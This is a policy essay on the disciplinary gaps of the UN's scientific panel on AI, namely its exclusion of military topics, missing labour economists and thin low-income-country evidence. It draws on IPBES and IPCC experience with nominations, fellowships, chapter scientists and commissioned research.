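Governments tightened the limit on military subjects during the negotiations. In June 2025, the United Nations' second draft of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The third draft, dated 24 June, limited the resolution itself to non-military AI. By 17 July, the fourth draft had extended the limit to the Panel's own activities, and the General Assembly adopted that wording in August.

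The drafts don't explain the change. Military powers may have insisted on it, and governments might not have agreed to create the Panel without it. But the limit excludes much of security studies, whose researchers examine how armies use new technology, how rivals respond and how wars start by mistake.

The UN General Assembly's resolution on *AI in the military domain* in turn leaves out the civilian domain. This division suits AI poorly because the same model can help a bank find flaws in its own software and help an army find flaws in an enemy's. Researchers who want to know how military demand affects the safety of civilian products would need evidence from both domains.

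### What IPBES tried

IPBES has had a similar shortage of social scientists and humanities scholars, and it has tried for years to recruit more. In November 2014, two German ministries asked the country's IPBES office to find out why there were so few. The office held a workshop a year later, and the participants wrote a brief for the IPBES plenary in February 2016. The next month, the research network Future Earth (2016) circulated an IPBES call for experts from the natural and social sciences, people with indigenous and local knowledge, and practitioners.

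The CVs of 97 experts on the IPBES assessment of Africa showed a general lack of expertise outside the natural sciences, so the assessment could not fully explain how people affect biodiversity.

*Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment* compares the people nominated to IPBES with those it selected and finds imbalances in both groups, which suggests that much of the problem arises at nomination. The regional and gender figures in IPBES's *Review of the nomination and selection processes* (2022) fit that pattern. Western Europe and similar countries supplied 39% of nominees and 38% of those selected, while women made up 37% of nominees and 39% of those selected. In a later selection, IPBES said it had aimed for balance "within the limits of the pool of nominations received".

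IPBES has a way around those limits. If the first selection leaves a gap in expertise, it can look for suitable people and have them nominated afterwards. By June 2022 it had added 334 experts this way to the 1,480 it had selected normally, so they made up about 18% of the total. (IPBES gives 23%, but that figure leaves the 334 out of the total.) This procedure works well for adding missing disciplines, because the selectors can see which ones are absent before they approach anyone.

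More than seven years after the German ministries raised the problem, IPBES couldn't show whether its efforts had brought in more social scientists. In the same review, it acknowledged that it had not systematically recorded experts' disciplines and so had too little data to analyse the balance. It planned to collect the data in future calls. An AI body could avoid this by adding one question about training to its application form.

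De Pryck and Hulme (2022) conclude in *What Has This Book Achieved?* that the participation of social scientists and humanities scholars in the IPCC remains limited despite its efforts. They report that contributors to their book care less about quotas than about whether people can contribute effectively and have influence once included.

### Fellowships, chapter scientists and travel money

IPBES announced a pilot fellowship for young researchers in 2015. According to a later call circulated by ESP (2018), a network for research on ecosystem services, fellows are chapter authors who attend their chapter's meetings, receive training and have a mentor. This gives them more say in the text than an assistant has. But the call was open to natural scientists, social scientists, humanities scholars and others, so the fellowship adds a missing field only if the selectors choose fellows from that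 field. The 2022 review breaks down some nominations of fellows by region, but not by discipline.

*Chapter scientists in the IPCC AR5* (Schulte-Uebbing, Hansen and colleagues, 2015) surveyed the chapter scientists who had assisted with the IPCC's impacts and mitigation reports, and 38 of 59 replied. Over 80% rated the experience as positive or highly positive. About a third had also become contributing authors.

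Pay made a difference to who took part and how much they did:

| | Volunteers | Paid assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 38 who replied | 34% | 66% |
| Usual route in | Open call | Hired by a chapter head, or through a job advertisement |
| From developing or transition countries | 54% | 8% |
| Time spent | About two-thirds worked under 6 hours a week | 56% worked 14 hours a week or more |
| Stayed to the end | 85% | 50% |

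The 54% and 8% come from small groups, seven of 13 volunteers and two of 25 paid assistants, but the difference is still large. It probably has more to do with the open call than with the lack of pay, because chapter heads who had money tended to hire people from their own institutes. An AI body should therefore try holding an open call and paying the people it selects, a combination the IPCC mostly didn't try.

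Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues conclude that the programme improved the reports, but they had been chapter scientists themselves. Their evidence on quality comes mainly from grateful authors and staff, and they didn't compare chapters that had assistants with chapters that didn't. They don't report the assistants' disciplines, so nobody can tell from the survey whether the programme widened the mix of disciplines. The physical-science group decided against a programme of its own, partly over concerns about balance and confidentiality, but at least a third of its chapter heads had assistants.

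Travel money solves a narrower problem. In the same survey, 15% of chapter scientists had missed author meetings because nobody would pay for their travel. Half of those who missed meetings worked for the impacts group, which had in principle arranged travel funds for everyone, so organisers should check that people know about the money and can get it in time. Nobody seems to have evaluated how the IPCC's own travel fund has affected the mix of disciplines. The fund selects people by country, so a sociologist from Ghana gets no priority over a physicist from Ghana.

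### Research commissioned before an assessment

Better recruitment won't produce research that doesn't exist. Assessment bodies usually can't pay for studies, but they can create demand for them. In 2015 governments at the UN climate talks asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming, a subject with little research. Scientists then produced many studies, and the IPCC published its report in 2018. Funders also became more interested in research on past climates as the IPCC gave it more weight.

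These cases show that researchers respond to requests, but not that researchers in under-represented fields do. Integrated assessment modellers were best placed to respond to the 1.5°C request because they already had the software and staff, and were used to timing papers for the IPCC. The request's effect is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how the literature would have developed without it.

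A general appeal for more research on AI and society would probably be answered by whoever is best organised. A request is more likely to help a missing field if it names the question and the method and comes with money. People who won't be writing the assessment should choose who gets the grants. Otherwise authors can identify a gap, win the money to fill it and then assess their own results.

### Three fields the UN Panel lacks

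Labour economists are under-represented on the Panel mainly because of how its members are selected. They have published a lot on AI and work in rich countries, although better data might help to reconcile the American and Danish findings. The Panel also accepts their evidence, including working papers. But governments asked for an interdisciplinary perspective without setting a minimum for any discipline. They also barred employees of the UN system, which rules out economists at the International Labour Organization. Guterres has confirmed which three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, and none of them specialises in labour.

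The effect is visible in the economics chapter by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which contains a mistake that a labour economist would have quickly corrected. The Panel states that early evidence on productivity is mixed, but supports this with American and Danish findings on employment, hours, wages and hiring, none of which measures productivity. A firm that produces the same amount with fewer young workers has raised its productivity while cutting employment.

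The Panel can fix this without waiting for new members in 2029. The UN General Assembly allows it to set up working groups and to consult outside experts informally. Three or four labour economists who disagree could review every claim about jobs. Economists from the International Labour Organization could take part because they wouldn't need seats on the Panel.

Much of the research on low-income countries is missing. The Panel's members write that the economic evidence is biased towards rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live. The evidence they cite for Latin America shows that exposure to AI, meaning having a job with tasks that AI could do, is concentrated among educated urban workers in formal jobs. It doesn't show how AI has affected workers, whether street traders or clerks.

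Health is further ahead. The Panel cites work on an AI tool for community health workers in Rwanda and a study of clinical support in Kenya whose first author appears to be Panel member Bilal Mateen. Having a member who knows such work helps, but someone else should judge how strong it is.

Selection is only part of the difficulty, since the Panel already has members from many developing countries. Drafting doesn't remove findings about inequality either, since two of the eight main findings are about unequal access and influence. More seats therefore wouldn't fill the gap, though they would add people who can describe it.

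Commissioned research could do more. In the resolution, governments encourage UN agencies to carry out research and mapping that would help countries build AI capacity. The agencies could help national statistics offices add the same five or six questions on AI to their labour surveys, including questions for people in informal work. The Panel could specify what it needs to know, and a donor could pay.

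International security differs in that it has a large literature, but the mandate excludes much of it. Appointing a specialist in military strategy would achieve little while the Panel can't consider her main subject. Some of the best evidence is also secret, which would be a problem under any mandate.

Only governments can remove that obstacle. They may reconsider the Panel's terms when they review the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. They probably won't allow a full assessment of military AI, but it would be more realistic for them to let the Panel describe risks that pass between military and civilian systems, using only published sources.

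However, the mandate doesn't explain the whole gap, since it covers misuse by non-state actors. The resolution doesn't prevent the Panel from consulting a terrorism scholar or a criminologist.

### What extra fields cost

Adding fields to an assessment can slow it down and leave less room for technical detail. De Pryck and Hulme write that people hope the IPCC can be like a Swiss army knife, one tool for every job. They write that its volunteers already have a heavy workload and that the literature keeps growing. Letting in new groups would also mean rewriting the rules and redistributing power, which takes time and causes arguments.

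The objection has some force for the UN Panel, which has only 40 seats and reports every year. If an economist takes a seat from a specialist in testing AI agents, fewer people are left to examine evidence that companies control. Discussions also take longer when members have to explain their standards of proof to each other. But at least 27 members now come from computing. If five of those seats went to missing fields, at least 22 would remain, and the Panel could choose them to cover the main technical subjects, so the loss of depth would probably be small.

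Several remedies need no seats at all. The estimates below are judgements, because nobody has measured most of these costs for an AI assessment:

| Remedy | Cost in authors' time | Effect on technical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Studies commissioned in advance | Low: somebody has to specify the question | None |
| Company data for statistics offices | Almost none | Could improve it |
| Paid chapter scientists from missing fields | Some training, then a saving | Could improve it |
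| Outside working group on one question | A few meetings | Little |
| Fellows who write as authors | Mentoring and checking drafts | Little |
| More seats for missing fields | Longer discussions | Some loss, if the number of seats is fixed |

Chapter scientists are the best answer to the objection because they take routine work off the authors, but they can't replace a lead author. A graduate student in economics could spot the confusion between employment and productivity, but would find it hard to overrule a professor who insisted on a conclusion.

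The remedies also differ in speed. The Panel's next annual report is due by May 2027, which leaves about seven months. An outside working group could start within weeks, and chapter scientists could follow a month or two later. New survey questions would probably take a year or more to produce results, so they would need funding now to inform the 2028 report.
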